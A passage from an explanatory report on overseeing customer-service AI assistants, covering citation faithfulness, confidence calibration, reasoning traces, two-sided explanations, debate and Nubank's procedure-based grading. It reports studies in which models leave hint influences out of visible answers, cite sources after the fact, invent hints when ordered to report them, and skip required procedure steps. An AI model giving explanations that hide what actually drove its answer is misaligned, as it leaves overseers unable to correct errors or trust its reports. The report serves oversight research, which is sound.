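In the main test the second share is zero, because without the planted words the model repeats its first answer. The result was between 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These figures come from a small open model, and three search agents built on it did about as badly. Larger models may have the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which introduced the test, found that a much larger model cited a randomly chosen document with planted text in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The test catches only citations that move toward matching words, but citations that don't move may also be afterthoughts.

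An overseer who only wants to know whether an answer is right can ignore this problem, because a page that supports the claim does so whether or not the model used it. The problem matters when someone needs to fix an answer, because correcting the linked page may change nothing if the model took its answer from somewhere else. A decision record would not show which source the model used, since the model had received both Batman passages, but a rerun without the linked page might.

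### Confidence scores

An assistant can also attach a confidence score to each answer. A manager could then review only the answers that score below 80%, but whether that is safe depends on what the score measures. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common methods. Software can read the probability that the model assigned to each word, ask the model to state a number, or ask the same question several times and measure how similar the replies are.

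None of these methods checks the answer against the company's policy. When a model could use either "refund" or "repayment", it gives each word a low probability, even if the customer is clearly owed the money. If it retrieves the same outdated article ten times, it may give the same wrong answer ten times.

A score is calibrated if answers marked 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. To test this, an analyst sorts answers into bands by their stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error:

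sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose 100 answers are marked 95% and 85 of them are right, while another 100 are marked 60% and 60 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the overall error is only 0.05, but all of it comes from the answers marked 95%, which a manager would be tempted not to review.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested were well calibrated on proof tasks. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. For most of the models, high confidence was too unreliable to use as a cut-off, although GPT-5.2 was very well calibrated at the top confidence level. The best three models all have newer successors, which are not necessarily better calibrated.

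*ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. A company that switches to a cheaper model should therefore retest its cut-off.

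The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was right as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%. The quiz had just 34 underlying questions, so these gaps are rough estimates.

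Confidence scores that are well calibrated on average may still be of little use to a reviewer. A model that gives 97% confidence for every answer and is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't show which answers are wrong. Sánchez reports that models searching a simulated folder of financial documents gave the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez argues instead for "receipts" that trace each statement to its supporting document, which is in effect the source check described above.

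Experiments on people give little reason to expect that displaying a score will improve their judgment. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 participants answer eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. Each participant saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlighting on uncertain words, or no score. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them search the web and open links less, as if they were treating the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

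In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI appeared than on whether its advice was correct, though both effects were small. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. But hedging helps only if the model does it when it is likely to be wrong, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that models are less accurate when they express certainty.

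A manager can still use confidence scores to decide which answers to read first. Before relying on the scores, the manager should check a few hundred answers against company policy and count the errors in each confidence band. After that, the manager should keep sampling answers from the high-confidence band.

### From the quiz to the service department

Kim and colleagues chose questions that their participants could not answer, and they warn that the results may not hold for people with prior knowledge. A service manager often knows the answer before reading the assistant's explanation. A manager who knows that earrings are non-returnable can see that "30 days" is wrong without a link. The manager can also look up a forgotten rule, which the participants were not supposed to do. Managers would therefore probably accept far fewer than 77% of wrong answers, though none of these experiments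 measured this.

Other differences make the manager's task harder. Theta was wrong half the time, but a reviewer may stop expecting errors from an assistant that is wrong once in fifty answers. Theta's links also all led to real and relevant pages. Links that often fail to do so would probably help less, and might even make wrong answers more convincing.

Experts may not check an AI's claims either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI's text with evidence in scientific papers and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text when editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the mental effort of the task. The study was small and measured how people edit text rather than how they approve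 answers, but a manager with many transcripts to review works under similar pressure.

A company can organize reviews in ways that make reviewers more likely to check sources. Participants in Kim and colleagues' smaller study, who thought aloud on a video call, opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, so the presence of an observer may not be the reason. A company could require reviewers to copy the supporting sentence into the review form, which they can't do without opening the page. It could also hide the assistant's explanation until the reviewer has written down what the policy requires. Kim and colleagues suggest a milder change, placing the sources above the explanation.

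## An experiment on reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Source links help when a single page answers the question. But some answers depend on several facts, such as a delivery date, a product category and an exception in the policy, and an overseer may want to see how the assistant combined them. Companies can display the reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares these three displays with a fourth, which argues both for and against the answer.

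### Five ways to present an exam answer

The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant judged whether the answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

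One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full trace, in which the model works through the problem and often checks its own work. A third group saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, much like the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users of their commercial assistants instead of the trace. For the fourth group, a different model wrote an explanation of why the answer was right, whether or not it was. For the fifth, the same model wrote reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

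| What participants saw | Judged correctly | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

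Guessing would score 50% in the first column, so nobody did very well. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different accuracy figures, such as 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for the summary, which fit the acceptance rates better. The discrepancies are too small to affect the argument.

### What the figures support

The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed level. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, because they raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. That is roughly true of the one-sided explanation but not of the full trace.

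The paper also claims that these displays increased false trust, which it defines as

wrong answers that people accepted ÷ all answers that people accepted.

When half the answers are wrong, someone who accepts answers at random scores 50%. Participants who saw only the answer scored lowest, at 47.3%. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues explain that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, but it also means that the explanations gave people useful information.

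The case for two-sided arguments is stronger, though it rests on very few judgments. The percentages imply that the two-sided and answer-only groups each made 192 judgments and accepted 110 answers. Of those 110, 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the two-sided group. People who read both sides were therefore slightly better at choosing which answers to accept, without being more suspicious overall.

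A difference of seven judgments could easily be due to chance. In the paper's main statistical test, which accounts for differences between people and between problems, people were more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. But these are two of twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and a strict correction for that many would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which neither result meets.

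In a simpler calculation in the appendix, the gain in accuracy over the answer alone is between −2.6 and +17.0 points, a range that includes no gain. In the main test, acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from acceptance with the answer alone (p = 0.156) or with the full trace (p = 0.139).

With 25 people per group, an experiment like this can reliably detect a difference of about 20 points in how often people accept wrong answers. To detect a seven-point difference, it would need roughly 180 people per group. The results are a good reason to try two-sided arguments, but the ranking of the displays could well change if someone repeated the experiment.

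Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model had written them without access to the first model's reasoning. They rated only 56.5% of the full traces as helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%), because most of those answers were wrong. A manager who can't follow an assistant's trace has some reason to check its answer more closely.

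On problems that participants said they could answer immediately, their judgments were most accurate when they saw only the answer (80.0%) and least accurate when they saw two-sided arguments (61.5%). The second figure is weak evidence because it may come from as few as 13 judgments, 8 of them correct. Still, it gives managers one more reason to write down what the policy requires before they read any explanation.

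### Flaws that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in a model's reasoning, whereas exam problems test whether people can judge an answer. They showed each of 800 US online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, contradicted an earlier step, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

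All three flaws can occur in a refund case. An assistant might leave out an exception for faulty goods, state that a parcel is both lost and delivered, or cite a delivery photo that doesn't exist.

Participants answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but only 39.4% with a missing step. Since 15.5% also reported an error in flawless reasoning, people were only modestly better than chance at noticing that something was missing. Their answers also depended on the model's final verdict:

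| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

"Right" here means the verdict matched the label in an existing collection of moral cases. When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors of every kind, including errors that weren't there. Compared with flawless reasoning, a contradiction raised the reporting rate by 51 points when the verdict was right and by 55 when it was wrong, so people noticed the flaw about equally well either way. The verdict mainly changed how willing they were to report an error. A manager who agrees with a refund decision may similarly be too quick to approve the reasoning behind it.

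Missing steps also reduced people's trust the least. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, participants overlooked it and still expressed strong agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other flaws. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced on their own. In customer service, a missing step may leave out an exception that determines the outcome of a customer's case.

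Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning contained phrases such as "it seems", 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it contained phrases such as "without doubt". These averages appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. A company could still instruct its assistant to leave out confident phrases when it explains a decision to staff.

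A more specific question may help reviewers find what is missing. Park and colleagues tested this with a language model as the reviewer. It caught 31% of the missing steps when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three flaws, with no increase in false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised the share to 90%, but it then also found fault with half of the flawless reasoning. Nobody has shown that people respond the same way, but a review form could ask which exceptions might apply and whether the assistant checked them.

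The participants judged moral questions about strangers, with no written policy to consult, and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Detection rates could be higher in a service department because managers know what the policy requires, or lower because they may only skim the reasoning.

### Why a trace may leave out the real reason

The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, even if that reasoning is flawless. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to an exam question. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

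*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that had been influenced by a hint, all from models whose reasoning traces could be inspected. The trace mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases, and the visible answer mentioned it in 32.9%. Only the trace mentioned it in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the visible answer did in 0.5%.

Suppose a customer's file contains a note that a colleague refused an earlier request. The assistant refuses the new one too, and tells the customer that the return period has ended. On these figures, the note would probably appear in the assistant's trace but probably not in its reply. The trace is therefore better evidence of what influenced the assistant. But a company that rents its model may receive only a summary of the trace, which could leave out the note.

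The researchers used a keyword search, which can detect whether a trace mentions a hint but not whether it describes the hint's influence correctly. *Lie to Me* (2026), which found a similar gap between traces and visible answers, treats such figures as only a rough indication. It also found that honesty about hints varied widely between model families, and that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that invited them to break rules. The finding about social pressure matters in customer service, where assistants often face insistent customers.

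These omissions may occur partly because a trace can help a model reach a right answer without accurately describing the model's reasons. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after writing traces that made no sense to a reader. They also cite evidence that whether a trace is sound is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

Ordering models to be more open can lead to false reports and less accurate answers. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested eleven models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of all trials, whether or not they followed it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). When Mehta ordered them to look for hints and report them, they always did, but they also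 reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of trials. Such a question tends to prompt a yes, so this doesn't prove that they had recognised the hint's influence. A manager who asks "Did the earlier refusal affect your decision?" will probably get the same answer whether or not it did. Mehta also relied on keywords, and the work is a single-author preprint.

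A counterfactual test is more informative. If an assistant says it refused a refund because the customer had opened the box, an engineer can rerun the case with the box unopened. If the assistant still refuses, the opened box probably wasn't the deciding reason. It could still have been a genuine reason, though, if the request was also too late, because the assistant would then refuse either way. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that models sometimes react strangely to artificially altered text.

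### Explanations as arguments to weigh

Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless see a use for explanations that may not be faithful. They suggest that people evaluate them as arguments. In their medical example, the model presents evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. In such cases, they would even have the system produce only arguments and no conclusion.

This is compatible with their warning that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because the two positions apply to different tasks. A manager deciding whether a refund is due can check an argument against the order and the policy. If the assistant writes that the courier delivered the parcel on 6 March and the courier's record confirms this, the argument holds, whatever led the model to produce it. But to prevent the next wrong refusal, the manager needs to know what caused the last one,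 and a good argument may point to the wrong cause.

Herrewijnen and colleagues offer an opinion and report no experiment. Palod and colleagues' results give that opinion some support. People judged more accurately with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, although most of these differences could be due to chance. Park and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in the proposal. A one-sided argument omits the opposing arguments, and readers notice omissions least. Including those arguments is one way to address this weakness.

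### Debate before a non-expert judge

Presenting both sides has a longer history in research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters access to a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results further.

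Later studies found that this benefit depends on what the debaters know. According to Carro and colleagues' review, judges who had the same information as the debaters didn't consistently do better with a debate than on their own. A 2026 study found that debates help only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A manager who knows the refund policy better than the assistant may therefore gain little from its arguments, but could still benefit from facts the assistant found in the order system.

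In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

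The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, which makes the comparison less clear. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate. The subjects differed, and debate did not make lay judges reliable in either study.

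Debate didn't consistently help AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. Having a second model read both sides may therefore not lead to better decisions about refunds.

Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations were simpler than these debates because a single model wrote both sides at once, without rebuttals. Such explanations take less computation to produce and less time to read, but a weak argument can go unchallenged.

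### A for-and-against note on a disputed refund

Suppose a customer ordered a coffee machine on 2 March and wrote on 19 March that it leaked. The assistant refused a refund because the fourteen-day return period had ended. The customer complained, and a manager has to decide. A for-and-against note could look like this:

| Side | Argument | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| For the refusal | The customer wrote 17 days after placing the order. | Order record |
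| For the refusal | Customers can return unwanted goods for only fourteen days. | Returns policy, section 2 |
| Against the refusal | The fourteen days begin on delivery. The courier delivered the machine on 6 March, 13 days before the message. | Returns policy, section 2; courier's record |
| Against the refusal | The customer reported a leak, and the time limit for unwanted goods does not apply to faulty ones. | Customer's message; returns policy, section 5 |
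| Still unknown | Did the machine leak on arrival, or did someone damage it later? | Ask the customer for photos |

Both arguments for the refusal are accurate, but they omit information that counts against it. A manager who read only those arguments would probably agree with the refusal. The whole note shows the manager which two policy sections to read and which date to confirm. If the entries are correct, the refusal was wrong on the assistant's own grounds, and the remaining question is what caused the leak.

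The right-hand column is essential because the opposing arguments can be empty without it. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone might misapply a rule or make an arithmetic mistake, which could be said of any calculation. The equivalent in a refund note would be "The assistant may have misread the policy", which gives the manager nothing to check. The instructions for the note should require every argument to cite a record or policy section, and should allow the model to write that it found nothing on one side. Mehta's models invented hints when instructed to look for them, and a model required to object to every decision may likewise invent objections.

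Such notes are better suited to disputes than to routine checks. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sides rejected 32.3% of the right answers, while those who read a one-sided explanation rejected 26.0%. But the share of wrong answers accepted was 11.1 percentage points lower among those who read both sides. At those rates, the two-sided version leads to more correct decisions only when more than about 36% of the answers are wrong. An assistant with that error rate shouldn't be answering customers, but the share of wrong answers could plausibly be that high among the refusals that customers dispute. A company can estimate it by having experienced staff review a sample of past disputes.

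The company should also generate the note separately from the assistant's original reply, with fresh access to the order and the policy. Otherwise the model may repeat the same misreading in both columns. Even with a separate note, the manager needs the decision record and a rerun to find out why the assistant counted from the wrong date.

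## Nubank: written procedures and graded conversations

A for-and-against note can help settle one dispute, but no manager could read one for every conversation at a large bank. Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, writes down the steps its assistants should follow, then has a second language model grade the conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five assistants that the bank built this way. The authors all worked at Nubank, and outsiders can't check the paper's figures because the conversations behind them are private.

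### From staff manual to routine

Most service departments have standard operating procedures that tell staff how to handle each type of request. Nubank turned its own into "routines", which are ordered, plain-language steps included in the model's instructions. The routine for a customer whose new card hasn't arrived has five steps. The assistant greets the customer and frames the case, fetches the tracking data, and compares it with the expected delivery time. It then asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge, and offers a replacement card if the problem remains.

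A routine has to spell out things that staff would take for granted. When Nubank moved this assistant from the model GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it began replying without first looking up the customer's data. GPT-4.1 had done the lookup without being told to, but GPT-5 followed the text more literally. Adding one instruction to look up the data before replying solved the problem.

The model also receives general instructions on tone and compliance, reply templates it can adapt, descriptions of the bank systems it can use, and a scratchpad that records the facts gathered so far and the current step. Nubank gives each part of this design its own version number, so a release might combine version 4 of a routine with version 2 of the templates. If the assistant then starts skipping a question, the team can see which part changed and restore the earlier version.

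Gupta and colleagues write that "domain experts" revise individual parts, but they don't say whether those experts are engineers. Routines, templates and general instructions are ordinary prose, so a service manager could read them, spot an outdated rule and propose new wording. The permissions, the logs and the connections to the bank's systems are code, so an engineer has to change them.

An edit that looks sensible can still make the assistant worse. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Nubank staff and the company that supplies its simulator, reports tests of five versions of a card-management assistant on simulated customers. The first version escalated unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. Two versions with manually revised instructions each did so in 34.0%, and only a revision based on examples from the simulation lowered the rate, to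 16.0%. Gupta and colleagues write that changing one step of a routine does not require retesting all the instructions, but a manager should at least have the whole routine retested, because a change to one step can affect whether the assistant reaches the next.

### Checking a transcript against a lost-card procedure

An invented procedure for a lost card might read as follows:

1. Find out whether the customer lost the card or someone stole it. If someone stole it, escalate to the fraud team.
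2. Block the card. Tell the customer only after the card system confirms the block.
3. List the last three payments and ask whether the customer recognizes them. If not, escalate to the fraud team.
4. Ask whether to send the new card to the address on file. If not, collect the full new address, including any apartment number.
5. Repeat the address and wait for a clear yes.
6. Order the card and give the delivery time that the system returns.

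On a Tuesday, a customer writes that she left her card in a taxi. The assistant tells her that it has blocked the card and asks where to send a new one. She gives the street address of the apartment building she has just moved to. The assistant orders the card and promises it by Friday, and she thanks it and leaves. The overseer goes through the procedure with the transcript and the decision record side by side:

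| Step | What the transcript and record show | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lost or stolen | The customer's first message answers the question. | Yes |
| 2. Block | The card system confirmed the block six seconds before the assistant mentioned it. | Yes |
| 3. Recent payments | The assistant never asked about them. | No |
| 4. Address | The assistant did not ask for an apartment number. | No |
| 5. Confirmation | The assistant placed the order without repeating the address. | No |
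| 6. Delivery time | The system returned "5 to 7 working days". | No |

This conversation would count toward the self-service rate, and the customer might rate it highly. She may only find out later that somebody used the card she lost in the taxi, or that the replacement went to a building with forty apartments.

The written procedure makes the missing question about payments easier to notice. Park and colleagues found that readers overlooked missing steps more than any other flaw in a model's reasoning, but an overseer who has the procedure knows to look for step 3. Only the record shows that the block had gone through and that "Friday" did not come from the card system.

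The overseer next checks which version of the procedure was in force. If the bank added step 3 after this conversation, the assistant did as instructed at that point, and the overseer may want to find other customers who were never asked. If step 3 was already there, the assistant did not follow it, and rewording the step may not help.

### When the assistant doesn't follow the procedure

A written procedure explains an assistant's behaviour only if the assistant followed it, and a correct result doesn't prove that it did. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a payment at a US bank that requires written confirmation of such complaints. The assistant must tell the customer this and say where to send the confirmation. An assistant that never mentions the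 requirement can still file the same dispute as one that explains it.

The models achieved the right result in 69.3% of 840 conversations, but they also met every requirement for how to get there in only 13.8%. A single lapse, however minor, failed the whole conversation, and a language model judged some of the requirements. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 had reached the right result but a grader had flagged its conduct. A review confirmed faults in 30 of them, including misstated cancellation rules and offers of compensation that the policy did not allow.

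Nubank had the same problem. Gupta and Braithwaite write on its engineering blog that the card-delivery assistant originally had to check the delivery status, verify the address and order a replacement, in that order. It often got the order wrong or stopped partway, so the engineers wrote a program that carries out all three steps and left the model to decide only when to run it.

Salesforce, which sells a service assistant called Agentforce, has also moved key steps into fixed rules. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports one executive's complaint that models tend to fail to follow specific instructions, although a spokesperson denied that the company was retreating from the technology. Another executive told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex.

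In the lost-card case, a program could block the order until the customer has confirmed the address, so the assistant could no longer skip step 5. But the overseer can't read the program, so an engineer would have to describe it in plain language. The overseer could test that description by trying to order a card without confirming the address.

Fixed code is less suitable for steps that require judgment, such as deciding whether a customer's account suggests theft. For those, a second model can monitor the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converted written policies into flow charts and had a checking model work out the next step after each customer message. In simulated airline, retail and telecom service, the share of tasks that the assistant completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. In telecom, where the procedures were most clearly divided into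 steps, it rose from 19% to 61%.

### Building a grader step by step

An overseer can check perhaps a few dozen transcripts a week against the procedures. Gupta and Braithwaite report that a grader at Nubank checks every conversation. Its verdicts are useful only if they match those of people who know the rules, so Gupta and colleagues list steps to complete, in order, before relying on it.

The team first writes pass-or-fail criteria. It wrote five for card delivery. One checks whether the assistant collected enough of a new delivery address, defined as the street and number, city, state and postcode, plus at least one further detail such as an apartment number or a landmark.

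Three Nubank operations analysts who knew the business rules then independently scored the same conversations, giving each a pass or a fail and writing down why. The majority verdict became the standard for the grader. The analysts scored between 90 and 888 conversations per criterion, and Gupta and colleagues consider a few hundred good verdicts enough.

The next step is to measure how well the people agree. The simplest measure is the share of conversations on which they reach the same verdict, but this can look high just because most conversations pass. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

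kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters both pass 85 of 100 transcripts and both fail 5. On the other 10, each rater fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90%. Each passes 90 transcripts in total, so if they had assigned their verdicts at random, both would have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

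A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the raters disagree about failures, which matter most to an overseer. Of the 15 transcripts that at least one rater failed, both failed only 5. If each had failed half of the transcripts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. When kappa is low, the raters should discuss the transcripts they disagree on and clarify the criterion, since a grader can't learn a standard that people apply inconsistently.

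One safeguard in Gupta and colleagues' method is a minimum level of human agreement, and they give 0.8 as an example of high agreement. But they do not report how closely their own three analysts agreed, so it isn't clear how consistent the standard was.

Nubank then tuned the grader with a program called GEPA. One model grades conversations, and a stronger model uses its mistakes and the analysts' written reasons to propose better instructions. The team used 70% of the scored conversations for tuning and the other 30% for a final test. This test is essential because a grader could do well on the conversations used for tuning and badly on new ones.

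The grader's instructions for the address criterion grew from about 12 lines to 80. With the short version, the grader marked the assistant down for not collecting an address even when the customer wasn't getting a new card or had confirmed the address on file. With the longer version, the grader first checks whether the customer needs a new card, then whether the bank is sending a physical one, and then whether it is going to the address on file. The grader assesses how the assistant collected the address only if the address is new. An overseer can read these instructions and object to them, such as to the rule that asking only for a "complete address" counts as a failure.

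The final test compares the grader with the analysts' majority verdicts:

| What the grader checks | Conversations scored | Always giving the more common verdict | Short instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address details | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

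Gupta and colleagues do not report accuracy for the fifth criterion, whether the assistant fully resolved the request. Managers probably care about this criterion most.

Tuning helped on all four criteria in the table, but the best-looking result, 88.9% accuracy, is the least certain. It comes from 27 conversations (30% of 90). The grader judged 24 of them correctly, only three more than it would have by giving every conversation the more common verdict. Its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 72% and 96%. The paper reports a margin of error of zero for the 88.9%, but that measures only how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the grading on the same conversations.

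The researchers also compared seven models' verdicts on the replacement-card criterion. With the short instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of zero, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same verdict. With the tuned instructions, their kappa rose to 0.745, and the best pair of models reached 0.950. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a well-written criterion gives stable scores across models from different vendors, but all seven models came from OpenAI. Models from one company may make the same mistakes, and even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show that their verdicts were right.

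The paper does not report kappa between the grader and the analysts, but the published accuracy figures are enough to estimate it. The estimates are about 0.64 for replacement cards, about 0.54 for concise replies, between 0.4 and 0.5 for the use of delivery data, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for address details. All of these are well below 0.8. A grader like this can still help compare two versions of an assistant, provided it makes similar mistakes on both. It is much less suitable for judging a single conversation, so an overseer should not discipline a supplier or refuse a complaint because of one failing grade.

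### Results with real customers

Nubank compared new versions of its assistants with existing ones on live traffic. It measured satisfaction with a net promoter score, collected right after each conversation. Customers say how likely they are to recommend the service, and the score is the percentage of promoters (those very likely to) minus the percentage of detractors (those unlikely to). If 60% are promoters and 20% are detractors, the score is 40. A customer who moves from detractor to promoter counts twice, so a gain of 37 points could come from fewer than a fifth of customers making that move.

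| Assistant | Score compared with human agents | Change in self-service rate | Change in net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +4.8 | +38.3 |
| Product explanation | −6.2 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +7.5 | +4.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +29 | +37 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +2.9 | +40 |

All figures are in percentage points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the small drop in self-service for product explanation to temporary technical failures.

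The card-delivery gains are large, but the starting point was low. The earlier assistant could only search help pages and transfer customers to a human agent. Later versions gained a written procedure, access to tracking data and the ability to order a replacement card, among other changes. Customers waiting for a card will naturally be happier with an assistant that can order a replacement. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the written procedure or the grading.

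A company can also raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to human agents, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. That probably doesn't explain these results, since the self-service rate rose along with satisfaction in four of the five cases. (Other ways in which service figures can mislead come up in the section on Klarna.)

The comparison with human agents is less reliable. At Nubank, customers reach a human agent after the assistant fails or hands them over, so human agents probably see harder cases and more frustrated people. If the two had handled the same requests, the human agents' lead might well have been larger. A fair test would assign similar customers at random to the assistant or a human agent.

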